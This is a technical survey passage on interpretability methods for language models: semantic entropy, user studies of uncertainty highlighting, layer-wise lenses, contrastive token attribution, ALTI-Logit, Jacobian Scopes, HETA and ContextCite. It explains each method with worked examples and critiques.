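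The tree contains only what the search kept. Suppose that after "The company was founded" the model gives "in" 0.5, "by" 0.3 and "near" 0.2. A search of width 2 drops "near". The most probable remaining pairs are "in 1998", with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and "by two", with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 after "near", then "near Paris" is the most probable pair overall, with 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, but the tree doesn't show it. Edge thickness can also mislead. If the search had kept "near", a very thick edge would lead from it to "Paris", and the reader would have to multiply along the path to see that the pair had a probability of only 0.19. When a model samples its text, the sentence the user received may not be in the tree.

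### Grouping answers by meaning

Token probabilities reflect both the model's uncertainty about the facts and the different ways it could word them. The low probability of "Paris" may arise because the model could have given a year after "founded in", even if it was sure where the company was founded. Similarly, a model that gives a high probability to a company having lost money may divide it among synonyms such as "loss", "deficit" and "shortfall", so that none of the words looks certain.

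Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to separate the two. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation as sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the procedure takes the answers one at a time and starts a new group whenever an answer fits none of the existing ones.

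Suppose we ask a model where the company was founded and sample ten answers: four say "Paris", three "In Paris", two "Paris, France" and one "Lyon". If we treat these as four different strings, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If we group them by meaning, they split nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the same counts had gone to Paris, Lyon, Lille and Nice, grouping would leave the entropy at 1.85 bits. The entropy after grouping is therefore high only when the answers name different cities.

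When token probabilities are available, one can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the usual form, in which $\bar p(x^{(i)})$ is the probability of answer $i$ divided by the total for all the sampled answers:

$$p(C_k) = \sum_{x^{(i)} \in C_k} \bar p(x^{(i)}), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\log p(C_k).$$

One drawback is that long answers get little weight. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that the answers' probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model.

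A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy only measures whether the model's answers agree, so it is zero if the model gives the same wrong city ten times. Computing it also takes many runs, though *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a small classifier to predict it from the network's internal state in a single run. And since the score belongs to the whole answer, it doesn't show which word to check. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates uncertainty for separate spans, also from internal states, which makes highlighting possible again.

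### What readers do with highlights

In interviews for *U-Lens* (2026), people reading long answers from language models found it hard to judge directly which information was uncertain, and relied instead on cues in the text and what they already knew. Controlled studies provide little evidence that colouring words by token probability solves this problem.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. Each task had a ten-minute limit and came with a flawed solution from Codex, a code-writing model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed while repairing the same code. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters.

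| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights hardly affected what people changed. They kept 73.9% of the tokens highlighted this way, and 76.8% of the same tokens when they worked without highlights. They kept 35.3% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens without highlights.

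The code suggests why. In one task, deleting a stray "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the program could have continued in many ways. In another, Codex used the keyword "end", which doesn't exist in Python, and the highlights didn't cover it. The solution looks like Ruby, where "end" is a very likely word at that point. An error that fits the text before it can therefore have a high probability. The highlights for likely edits show what good highlights might achieve, but no tool could produce them this way for new code, because they came from people who had already fixed the same errors.

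In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each of the four conditions had three translators per language. One group saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a model trained on human error annotations, or corrections that other translators had agreed on. The uncertainty highlights marked words whose log-probability varied most over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, rather than using plain probabilities.

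No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. The Italian translators changed 5% of the characters without highlights and 12–16% with them, while the Dutch translators changed 14% without and 9–11% with them. To check whether the highlights were well placed, Sarti and colleagues compared them with the edits of translators who had seen none. The Italian group had changed 11% of the characters that the uncertainty highlights marked, compared with 6% for randomly placed highlights, and the Dutch group had changed 22% and 16%. The uncertainty highlights were therefore better than chance, but professionals would have left most of the marked text unchanged.

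The highlights did help with serious mistakes. The researchers had planted 13, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Only the uncertainty highlights marked all 13. This test may overstate their accuracy, since the translation model hadn't written the planted words and likely gave them low probabilities. The model's own errors would be harder to catch. Most of the translators said the highlights were not useful, including those who saw the human corrections.

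The newest of these studies suggests that displaying probabilities may make people accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people, 48 per condition, eight difficult medical questions with answers written in advance by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word on a red background that darkened as the word's probability fell. This group accepted the model's answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group without uncertainty information. Acceptance rose about as much for wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as for right ones (from 83% to 89%), and the group was no more accurate (64.8% against 65.7%). Some participants said the colours guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise". The difference in agreement only just reached significance and the study tested many outcomes, so the result needs to be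 replicated.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level colours reassure readers. A possible reason, described in *SpanUQ*, is that readers who see a few marked words may assume someone has checked the rest. An interface should therefore state that unmarked text is unchecked. Codex and GPT-4o-mini are old now, but a better model would still reach places where a sentence could continue in several acceptable ways, and probability highlights would still mark them.

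### Reading a prediction layer by layer

The displays so far show the model's final probabilities. A language model builds these up over a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector at every token position. Only after the last layer does it multiply this vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns it into logits. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

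$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is usually a heat map with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell shows the top token and a number such as its probability. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the map as showing what the model would output if it had to produce an answer at that layer. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a twelve-layer model reads "A B C A B", and the token "C" might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rise to first place by the end. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the lens on letter-counting questions to find where in the network later layers suppress the correct answer.

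The method assumes that early layers store information in the same form as the last one, which is often untrue. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method's readouts are unreliable in early layers, and it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A strange word in an early cell may therefore reflect a bad decoding of the vector rather than the model's prediction.

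The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the final step (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). Training fits the matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and made one computation visible six layers earlier. However, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated an analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses and, in a small exploratory check, found no sign that the choice of lens affected its results.

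Training the tuned lens on the final output also introduces a bias. When an early vector contains little information about the next token, the best prediction is a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's early readouts but are a minority in the logit lens's. These tokens could be the model's real first prediction or only a result of the lens's training, and the heat map alone can't show which.

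The tuned lens can also skip intermediate steps. Asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, a model may represent "France" on the way to "euro", but a lens trained to predict the final output has reason to show "euro" as soon as it can. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, tries to recover such steps. It measures how a small change in the vector at one layer changes the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

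$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In general, however, the top words are those that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The middle layers showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer and should not be read as predictions of the next token. Only the last few layers switched to the next token.

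The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers and can only show concepts that fit in one token. It also applies an average effect to a particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that this approximates the best linear readout, and that the error depends on how nonlinear the network is and how its vectors are distributed. With any lens, a word in a cell shows that the vector contains some information, but later layers may overwrite that information or not use it. Testing whether the answer depends on that information requires changing the vector and running the remaining layers again.

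### When the provider withholds probabilities

Layer-by-layer readouts need the model's internal vectors, so only people who can run the model themselves can produce them. The other displays need token probabilities, which LLM-FACETS obtains from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI but not from every provider. Even then, a service may return only the top few alternatives, which leaves the entropy uncertain. If the probabilities of the top five tokens total 0.9, the remaining 0.1 adds 0.33 bits to the entropy if it belongs to a single token and 1.66 bits if 10,000 tokens share it equally.

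Surprisal colours, ranks, entropy strips and probability trees cannot be shown if a model's provider returns only text. Semantic entropy can still be estimated. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a simpler form for such models, in which the probability of a meaning is the share of sampled answers that express it. Detecting rare answers this way takes many samples. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time has about an 82% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

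One can also prompt the model to state its confidence, as Villavicencio and colleagues did for their score on whole answers, but they note that such estimates are often too high. Another option is to compute the probabilities with an open model, as GLTR did with GPT-2 for texts of any origin. The colours then show the open model's probabilities, and it may assign a low probability to "Paris" when the model that wrote the text did not.

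## Explaining one generated token

A probability display can show that "barking" was one of several likely next words, but an attribution is needed to show which parts of the prompt favoured it. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give an example where the usual attribution helps little. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", gradient times input gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction.

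That score is reasonable because English needs a verb ending in "-ing" after "from", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But someone who asks why the model wrote "barking" probably wants to know why it didn't write another "-ing" verb, such as "crying" or "walking". Predicting a token involves several choices at once, such as part of speech, verb form and meaning, and an ordinary map adds up the evidence for all of them.

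### Subtracting the foil

A contrastive explanation names a foil, the word the model might have written instead, and explains the difference between the two scores. If $z_y$ is the logit of the actual token and $z_f$ that of the foil, the target score is

$$z_y - z_f = \log p_y - \log p_f.$$

The two sides are equal because the log-softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit. So using log-probabilities instead of logits makes no difference here, although it can change an ordinary ranking.

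Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods. In the formulas below, $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed out, and the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| Method | Contrastive score of token $i$ |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | $\big(z_y(x) - z_f(x)\big) - \big(z_y(x_{\neg i}) - z_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$ |
| Gradient times input | $x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_f)$ |
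| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_f) \rVert_1$ |

For the first two, one can compute a separate map for each word and subtract. This doesn't work for the gradient norm. If the two gradients have the same size but point in opposite directions, the difference between the plain scores is zero, while the contrastive score is twice either plain score. Adding a foil takes almost no extra computation. The gradient methods still need only one backward pass, and each occlusion run returns the logits of the whole vocabulary, so occlusion needs no more runs for ten foils than for one.

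Suppose the prompt words add the following amounts to three logits (the numbers are invented):

| | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" over "crying" | "barking" over "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| from | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first column of numbers is the plain map for "barking", in which "from" scores highest. With "crying" as the foil, "from" drops to zero and "dog" scores highest, at 1.3. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" scores highest, since people walk dogs but seldom ask anyone to stop a dog from walking. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2, where "dog" raised the score of "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raised it relative to "walking".

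Contrastive scores are easy to misread in two ways. The zero for "from" means that it helped both words equally, not that the model ignored it. The 1.3 for "dog" doesn't show that "dog" made "barking" more likely, because the score would also be 1.3 if "dog" had lowered "barking" by 0.2 and "crying" by 1.5. Showing the plain scores next to the contrastive ones prevents both misreadings.

An ordinary log-probability map is already partly contrastive, since it compares the chosen token with a probability-weighted average of all tokens. Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.5, "walking" 0.4 and "crying" 0.1. If the amounts in the table are gradient-times-input scores, the log-probability scores are 0.41 for "stop", 0.17 for "dog" and 0 for "from". The grammatical contribution of "from" cancels out, but the map mostly reflects the comparison with "walking", the likeliest alternative, so a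 reader interested in "crying" would miss how much "dog" mattered. With occlusion, "from" would probably still score high, because removing it would allow the model to write other kinds of words.

### Agreement with grammar

To check whether a foil improves the maps, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" over "himself" is "Katherine". They took eleven sets of such sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection for testing grammar, and wrote rules to find the evidence in each sentence. A map scores 1 if an evidence word ranks first, 1/2 if the highest one ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Averaging their results over the eleven sets gives:

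| | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Using a foil raised every average, though mostly by a small amount, and occlusion improved the most. Random scores do fairly well because the sentences are short. On GPT-Neo, gradient times input was no better than random, with or without a foil.

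The foil's effect varied with the distance to the evidence, which the averages don't show. For gradient times input on GPT-2, the foil helped in the seven sets where the evidence was typically two to four tokens back. For the gender of pronouns, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The foil lowered scores in the other four sets, where the evidence was usually the word just before the prediction. For nouns with irregular plurals, such as "this mouse" against "this mice", the score fell from 0.98 to 0.51. The plain map may have done so well on these four sets only because it tends to favour the last word whatever the question.

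These tests compare a map with a rule of grammar, but the model may have used a different cue. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" indicate a plural verb, but only "people" counts under the rule. A map that correctly showed the model relying on "many" would get a lower score.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw the start of a text and two candidate next words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "black" and "green", and guessed which one GPT-2 had rated more likely. GPT-2 rated the true next word more likely in exactly half of the examples, so students could not do well just by picking the true word. The students gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each condition.

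| | Correct predictions | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 64.9% |

With either method, the foil added 12 or 13 correct answers out of 800. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs put the gain at 1.5 percentage points, at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). It is also unclear which examples produced the gain. In the raw percentages, it came from examples GPT-2 got wrong, where students' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.3%, but in the statistical model the gain was significant only on examples GPT-2 got right. So the study is weak evidence that contrastive maps help people anticipate a model's mistakes.

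The effect on perceived usefulness was larger, at least for occlusion. But the students had to choose between two given words, which is the comparison a contrastive map shows. Someone reading a generated paragraph isn't given a pair of words and must first think of a foil.

### Choosing a foil

If the model made a mistake, the natural foil is the correct word. If it wrote "himself" about Katherine, contrasting "himself" with "herself" shows which words pushed it towards the wrong gender. Yin and Neubig looked at such errors and found that a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the opposite gender, had often influenced GPT-2. If the model made no mistake, the reader can pick a foil from its top alternatives.

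The foil should share everything with the actual word except the property being explained. "Crying" is a suitable foil for explaining the meaning of "barking" because both are "-ing" verbs. If the foil were "barks", most of the attribution would go to "from", and if it were "banana", the explanation would mix evidence for a verb with evidence for a dog's noise.

A suitable foil can also move credit from the prompt to the generated prefix. In one of Yin and Neubig's translation examples, the English sentence is "You cannot bring your dog here" and the French so far is "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". The model continues with "votre", the formal word for "your". The plain map highlights only English words, which can't explain the formality because "your" can be formal or informal. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the French words "Vous" and "pouvez" stand out.

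Yin and Neubig computed maps for common words against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences each, and grouped the foils with similar maps. The foils for "he" included a group of female pronouns, and those for "black" included one group of colours and another of nationalities and regions. For the noun "page", words such as "sheet" and "clicking" separated it from other singular nouns, while the article "a" separated it from plural ones. Trying one foil from each group may therefore be enough, since a second colour, for example, would add little to the first. Some groups were less clear, such as the main foils for "five", which were just frequent words like "the", "to" and "a".

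An analyst can also steer the result by choosing the foil. In the table of invented numbers, choosing "crying" supports the claim that the model reacted to "dog", while choosing "walking" supports the same claim about "stop". Both maps are correct, so the foil should be reported next to the map, and it is better to choose it before seeing the scores.

Contrasting two words is harder when they span several tokens. If a model splits "1998" and "1999" into "19" followed by "98" or "99", the contrast has to start at the second token. If the words have different numbers of tokens, the contrast can instead be the difference between their summed token log-probabilities.

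### Tracing a logit through the layers: ALTI-Logit

Gradients and occlusion treat the model as a function from input to output. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, instead add up what each part of the network contributed to a logit. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's vector. The final vector is therefore a sum, and so is the logit of a word $w$:

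$$z_w = x^0 \cdot U_w + \sum_{l}\sum_{j} a^l_j \cdot U_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot U_w.$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting vector at the last position, $a^l_j$ is the vector attention added from position $j$ in layer $l$, $m^l$ is the feed-forward output of layer $l$, and $U_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$. The formula leaves out some constant terms. Each product $a^l_j \cdot U_w$ is the amount, positive or negative, that position $j$ added to the logit of $w$ in layer $l$.

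The simpler version of the method, called Logit, adds up these numbers for each position over all the layers. It assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word, although after a few layers the vector also contains information from earlier words. ALTI-Logit corrects for this by estimating how much of each intermediate vector came from each input word and dividing the logits among the words in proportion. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the second and third positions add 10 and 4 logits to "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, so it receives $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

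As before, subtracting the foil's scores makes the result contrastive. When applied to the choice of "has" over "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", the word the verb must agree with. Contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and occlusion all failed to identify "report", and they disagreed with one another.

Ferrando and colleagues reused nine of the BLiMP sets. They dropped the two with many sentences like "Many people have", because of the ambiguity described above. They also added two harder tests. The first asks for the right verb form when the subject is on average 8 to 16 tokens away. The second uses sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the evidence for "Evelyn" is her name in the first clause. The averages below are for GPT-2 XL, with a foil in every method:

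| | BLiMP | Distant subjects | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Logit | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Correcting for mixed vectors helped when the evidence was far from the generated token, and made almost no difference on the short sentences. But gradient norm outscored ALTI-Logit, 0.72 to 0.51, on passive sentences such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", where the verb requires a living being.

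For translation, explanations can also be compared with human alignments, which mark the source word that corresponds to each translated word. On 508 German–English sentence pairs, Ferrando and colleagues' logit updates had an alignment error rate of 26.0%, compared with 36.4% for a gradient method and 48.6% for raw attention weights. This result used the contributions from the best layer, which one can identify only with human alignments.

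The scores don't add up to the full logit, because ALTI-Logit divides only the attention part among the input words and leaves out the feed-forward part, which can also matter. Ferrando and colleagues found a unit in one feed-forward block that consistently favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it favoured "movie" over "movies". ALTI-Logit's score for "this" doesn't include that effect. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so a word's score doesn't include its influence on how much the model attends to other words.

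ALTI-Logit shows which words' information reached the last position through attention and favoured the actual word over the foil. It needs the model's internal vectors, a calculation of how much every position contributed to every later one in each layer, and a formula that fits the model's design, but no gradients or repeated runs with altered inputs. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using it for debugging and together with other methods.

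### One logit, the whole distribution or confidence: Jacobian Scopes

The three scores that Liu and colleagues compared all come from one formula. Let $h$ be the final vector that the model turns into logits, and $J_t = \partial h / \partial x_t$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a chosen direction $v$, the influence of the token is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2.$$

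This measures how far a small change in the token's embedding can push $h$ along $v$. The software doesn't have to compute all of the large matrix $J_t$, because one backward pass from $v \cdot h$ gives the influence of every token.

In the Semantic Scope, $v$ is the output vector of the chosen word, so $v \cdot h$ is its logit. The result is essentially the plain gradient norm, and it combines grammar and meaning in the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that $v$ can be any direction, and that changing it changes what is being explained. Setting $v$ to the output vector of "barking" minus that of "crying" would turn the Scope into a contrastive gradient norm.

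The Fisher Scope asks which tokens most affect the whole distribution over next words. One can't simply take the gradient of the distribution's change. The usual measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the actual input is always zero. Its second derivative with respect to $h$ is not, and has a simple form:

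$$F = W_U^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\big) W_U,$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-word probabilities. The Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the direction in which $F$ is largest. This ignores all the other directions, but including 256 of them improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

The Temperature Scope is meant to show which tokens control the model's confidence. It uses the direction of $h$ as $v$, so $v \cdot h$ is the length of $h$. Doubling that length doubles every logit. If two words have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and after doubling they are 88% and 12%. Liu and colleagues used this Scope on a Llama model that was continuing series of numbers. For a chaotic but patterned series, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, they were mostly recent numbers.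 These are a handful of examples, but explaining the model's confidence suits them well because no single number is the obvious one to explain.

The Scopes take very little compute. On one workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the run that produced the prediction. Liu and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, which requires 20 backward passes. It clearly beat the Scopes in one of the 12 deletion comparisons, on translation with the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. That advantage disappeared when they replaced deleted tokens with a padding token instead of zeros. A Scope was then best or tied for best in all 12 comparisons, though the methods scored almost the same on the smaller Gemma model.

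The Scopes' scores have no sign, so a bright word may have made "barking" either more or less likely. The scores also describe only the effects of small changes to the actual input. Liu and colleagues attribute some high scores on early tokens to models' tendency to attend to the start of a text. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes can't explain why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying", because neither refers to a particular word.

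### Adding curvature: HETA

As the ReLU example for Integrated Gradients showed, a zero gradient can hide an input's influence. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to capture what gradients miss by combining three quantities for each input token $i$:

1. The gate $M_i$ estimates how much of the token's information can reach the last position through attention. It multiplies attention weights across layers, takes the size of the transmitted vectors into account, and scales the results to sum to 1.
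2. The curvature $S_i$ measures the second derivatives of the actual word's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full table of second derivatives (the Hessian) is too large to compute, so the method estimates $S_i$ from products of the table with random vectors.
3. The information term $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's next-word distributions with and without the token.

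The final score is

$$R_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with both weights set to 0.5 in the main experiments.

The case for curvature is weakened by the fact that second derivatives can be zero or tiny where the gradient is. Pramanik and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The gradient is zero there, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1. But the function is flat around that point, so its second derivatives are also zero. Their smooth example, $\log(1 + e^z)$, has much the same problem at $z = -5$, where the first derivative is 0.0067 and the second is 0.0066. Curvature does help at the bottom of a valley, such as $x^2$ at 0, where the gradient is zero and the second derivative is 2. In the ReLU example, only masking the token could reveal the effect, and only if the replacement moved the input far enough.

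The gate can also give a low rank to a word with a large effect. Suppose one word has a gate of 0.6, a curvature of 0.2 and an information term of 0.4, and a second word has values of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.4. Their scores are 0.18 and 0.08, so the first word ranks higher, although removing the second changed the model's predictions three and a half times as much. Since curvature and KL divergence have different units, equal weights don't give them equal influence.

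Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods, including Integrated Gradients, attention rollout, ContextCite and ReAgent, which replaces input tokens and measures the effect on the prediction. In the main tests, they weakened the input tokens according to the scores each method gave them and measured how the output distribution shifted. HETA had the best results in all of these tests, by wide margins. With the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on a test of long-range dependencies, it scored 10.3 on one of the two measures, against 2.05 for the next-best method. HETA may have an advantage in these tests because its information term also measures how the output distribution shifts when a token is removed.

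Their second test is harder to trust. It used 2,000 texts that combined part of a story with a science passage and a question about the science. The measure adds up the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage and subtracts the attribution on the story. The attributions are supposed to sum to 1 and HETA's are never negative, so its score can't exceed 1. The reported scores for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, so they can't come from the formula as stated. Pramanik and colleagues also describe the labels for the relevant words as human annotations in places, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them. The science passage also always comes second, closer to the question, and this gives an advantage to any method that favours recent words.

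HETA requires much more computation than a Scope. For a 500-token prompt, its formulas as written require 500 runs, each with a masked token, and at least 500 second-derivative calculations, while a Scope requires one backward pass. Pramanik and colleagues reduce the work by approximating the curvature within windows of 512 tokens. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they also use only the last six layers. They still list running time, memory and long texts as limitations.

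The score measures how much the prediction at this position depends on each earlier token, but it has no sign and no foil. Removing "from" would greatly change the predictions after "Can you stop the dog from", so HETA's information term would probably be large for that word too. Contrastive occlusion is a better first choice for learning why the model wrote "barking" and not "crying". It needs only the masked runs, and its scores show which of the two words each token pushed the model towards. In Yin and Neubig's grammar tests, it did best on average on GPT-Neo and close to best on GPT-2.

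## Explaining a generated passage

Readers usually want to know where a whole sentence or claim came from, so methods must combine the explanations of individual tokens or replace them. These methods differ mainly in how they treat the text the model wrote before the passage. Some ignore it, some trace influence through it, and some have the model regenerate it.

### Adding up rows

Row summation is the common practice, described earlier, of adding up the maps for a passage's tokens and leaving out the credit assigned to generated text. As with Integrated Gradients, adding up maps from occlusion or gradient times input gives the map for the passage's summed log-probability. With gradient times input, one backward pass from that sum is therefore enough for a passage of any length. Scores that involve norms or second derivatives don't combine so simply. Pramanik and colleagues extend HETA to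 spans by aggregating its scores over the target tokens, which takes computation roughly proportional to the span's length.

The sum hides opposing effects, as it did for "Palm Coast", so it is better to keep separate rows for a passage that makes several claims.

To get one score per prompt sentence, the reader must group the columns too. Walker and Ewetz average all the scores between the tokens of one sentence and the tokens of another. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains one token with a score of 1 and 19 with a score of 0, while each token of a 4-token sentence scores 0.1. The short sentence ranks higher by average (0.1 against 0.05), but the long one ranks higher by sum (1 against 0.4). Averaging can hide a single decisive word in a long sentence, but summing can rank a long sentence too high by adding up many small scores that are mostly noise.

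Removing each sentence as a whole avoids this choice. Walker and Ewetz do this for methods that alter the input. The effect can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each word separately. If a sentence mentions "Paris, the French capital", removing either phrase alone may change little because the other still identifies the city.

### Words that belong to the same fact

Explaining a generated passage also requires deciding which output tokens to group. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses an answer which says that a company earned one million and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013 respectively. A reader who selects "one" wants the evidence for the 2012 earnings. But most language models process text from left to right, so the model's internal state at "one" contains no information from "million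 dollars" or "2012", which come later. Scores computed at that position may therefore point to the wrong figure in the source documents.

The later words can't have caused the model to write "one", because they didn't exist yet. They matter because they identify the fact the reader is asking about.

Ding and colleagues find these words with a dependency parser. Their method starts from "one", goes up the tree to the nearest verb, "earned", and collects the words below it, except for parallel items such as "two million dollars" and "2013". For each collected word, it takes the two prompt tokens with the highest attention weights in a middle layer. The evidence for "one" consists of all these tokens except any that stand alone in the document.

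On two datasets, they checked how often the method found the passage or sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence:

| | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, without the parser | 79.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2, with the parser | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama 2, without the parser | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2, with the parser | 94.0% | 78.2% |

Using every word of the sentence worked less well, perhaps because it mixes the facts about 2012 and 2013. Using attention weights from a model that processes text in both directions also did worse. Adding the parser lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points when Ding and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of the collected words instead of taking the union of their evidence.

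The parser also helped find passages the model had depended on. For Qwen2's own answers to QuoteSum questions, removing the passage chosen with the parser lowered the log-probability of the selected words by 6.17, compared with 4.08 for the passage chosen without it and 6.41 for the best possible choice. Answers in both datasets mostly copy the source's wording, so it is unclear how well the method would handle paraphrases.

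### Removing parts of the context: ContextCite

*ContextCite* treats the passage as one output and estimates how its probability depends on which parts of the context are present:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources, where each has an even chance of staying, and compute the probability of the original response. Repeat this with, say, 32 selections.
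3. Fit a linear formula to the results, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if it was not: $$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$
4. Report the weight $w_i$ as the score of source $i$.

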